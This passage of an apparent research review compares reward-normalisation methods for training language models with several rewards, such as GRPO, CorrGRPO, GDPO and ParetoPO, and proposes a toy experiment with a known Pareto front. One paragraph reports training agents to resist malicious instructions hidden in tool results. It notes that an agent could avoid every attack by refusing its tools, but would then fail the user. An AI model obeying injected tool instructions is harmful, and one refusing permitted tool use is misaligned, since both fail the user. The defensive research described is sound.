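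CorrGRPO keeps GRPO's numerator but replaces the variance under the square root with the sum of all the correlations between rewards, counting each reward's correlation with itself as 1. The numerator for every answer to a prompt is still divided by the same number, so the answers' order and relative advantages don't change. The new divisor changes only how much influence each prompt has relative to the others. Unlike CorrGRPO, GDPO can reverse the order of two answers.

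In the earlier two-answer example, CorrGRPO gives the answers −0.5 and +0.5 whether the better one earns one reward or both, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases, which was the motivation for GDPO. Yet CorrGRPO averaged higher than GDPO on the coding tests at every model size, including 51.5 against 48.9 with 7 billion parameters. This suggests that the distinction may matter less than Liu and colleagues supposed.

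Another explanation is the size of the updates. In the coding task, no weighted reward has a standard deviation above 0.3, so dividing by correlations will usually produce much smaller advantages than GRPO does. Smaller advantages make any KL penalty relatively stronger, which might also explain why Hu and colleagues' models kept producing more varied answers during training. Running GRPO with smaller advantages would test this.

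Hu and colleagues also trained agents to complete a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in tool results. An agent could resist every attack by refusing to use its tools, but it would then fail the user. On a benchmark not used in training, CorrGRPO raised a combined score for usefulness and security from 31.4% to 47.9% for one 7-billion-parameter model, and by 1 to 3 points for two others. Hu and colleagues did not compare CorrGRPO with GDPO on this task.

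### One operating point or a whole front

Most of these experiments train with only one set of reward weights per method, so they show only one of the trade-offs each method can reach. If one method produces more accurate answers and another produces shorter ones, they may have reached different points on the same Pareto front. Even when one method does better on both measures, the other might match it with different weights.

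*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests more trade-offs than most papers. Its method, ParetoPO, trains models to answer correctly with few tool calls. It first adjusts the size of the combined reward according to how much new results increase hypervolume. It then ranks the answers to each prompt by Pareto dominance and gives better-ranked answers higher advantages. The user's weights affect only the order of answers within a rank, so changing the scale of a reward can't move an answer to a different rank.

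On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 80.0% with 0.9 tool calls per problem. GRPO with a reward for accuracy alone scored 77.8% with 2.1 calls. The researchers did not test GDPO. They also trained ParetoPO with five weightings:

| Weight on accuracy | Accuracy | Tool calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 71.5% | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 78.2% | 0.8 |
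| 0.5 | 79.2% | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 80.0% | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 78.7% | 1.1 |

The results for 0.5 and 0.6 dominate the last one. If training found the best policy for each weighted sum, a higher weight on accuracy could never lower the average accuracy reward. The drop from 80.0% to 78.7% amounts to only six or seven problems, so it may be due to chance, but a question-answering task showed a similar small drop.

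These papers also use the word "front" to mean different things. Li and colleagues plot checkpoints from a single training run, which show how the trade-off changed over time rather than the choices a user would have. Hu and colleagues plot different methods and model sizes. Liu and colleagues come closer to showing a user's choices with their four length weights, but only for one model on mathematics. Ye and colleagues remove rewards and vary their weights, while He and colleagues report one setting per task. None of these comparisons measures the distance to the true front, which is unknown for a language model.

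### A small experiment with a known front

Toy tasks have known fronts, but the usual methods for solving them don't produce these distortions. An exact solver works with average returns, so it never divides by the standard deviation of a sampled group, and the weights stay where the designer sets them. A table also stores each state separately, so multiplying all the advantages in one state by the same positive number changes how fast the agent learns there, but not which action is best. But a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so larger updates on one prompt can undo learning on another.

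A researcher could study the distortions by training with GRPO and its variants on a one-step task. The task might have 20 prompts with five possible answers each, and a known reward vector for every answer. The best policy for any weighting picks the answer with the highest weighted score for each prompt, so the front is easy to calculate. After training on small groups of sampled answers, the researcher could compare the average return with the point that the stated weights should select, and work out which weights would have selected the point that training reached.

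One difference between GRPO and GDPO can be worked out without an experiment. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with equally weighted rewards of (10, 0) and (0, 1). GRPO favours the first answer. Under GDPO, the two normalised rewards cancel, so both answers have an advantage of zero however many of each the model samples. Ignoring the difference in scale is helpful if the units are arbitrary, but harmful if 10 really is ten times as valuable as 1.

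The full experiment would change one thing at a time. Multiplying a reward by ten should change GRPO's result but not GDPO's. Adding slight noise to a reward that the model has mastered would test the explanation from He and colleagues, and including the same reward twice would test the effect of correlation between rewards. Running each version with a table and then with a small shared network would separate distortions within a prompt from competition between prompts. Each run would take little computation, so the researcher could repeat it hundreds of times to see which differences are larger than chance would produce.
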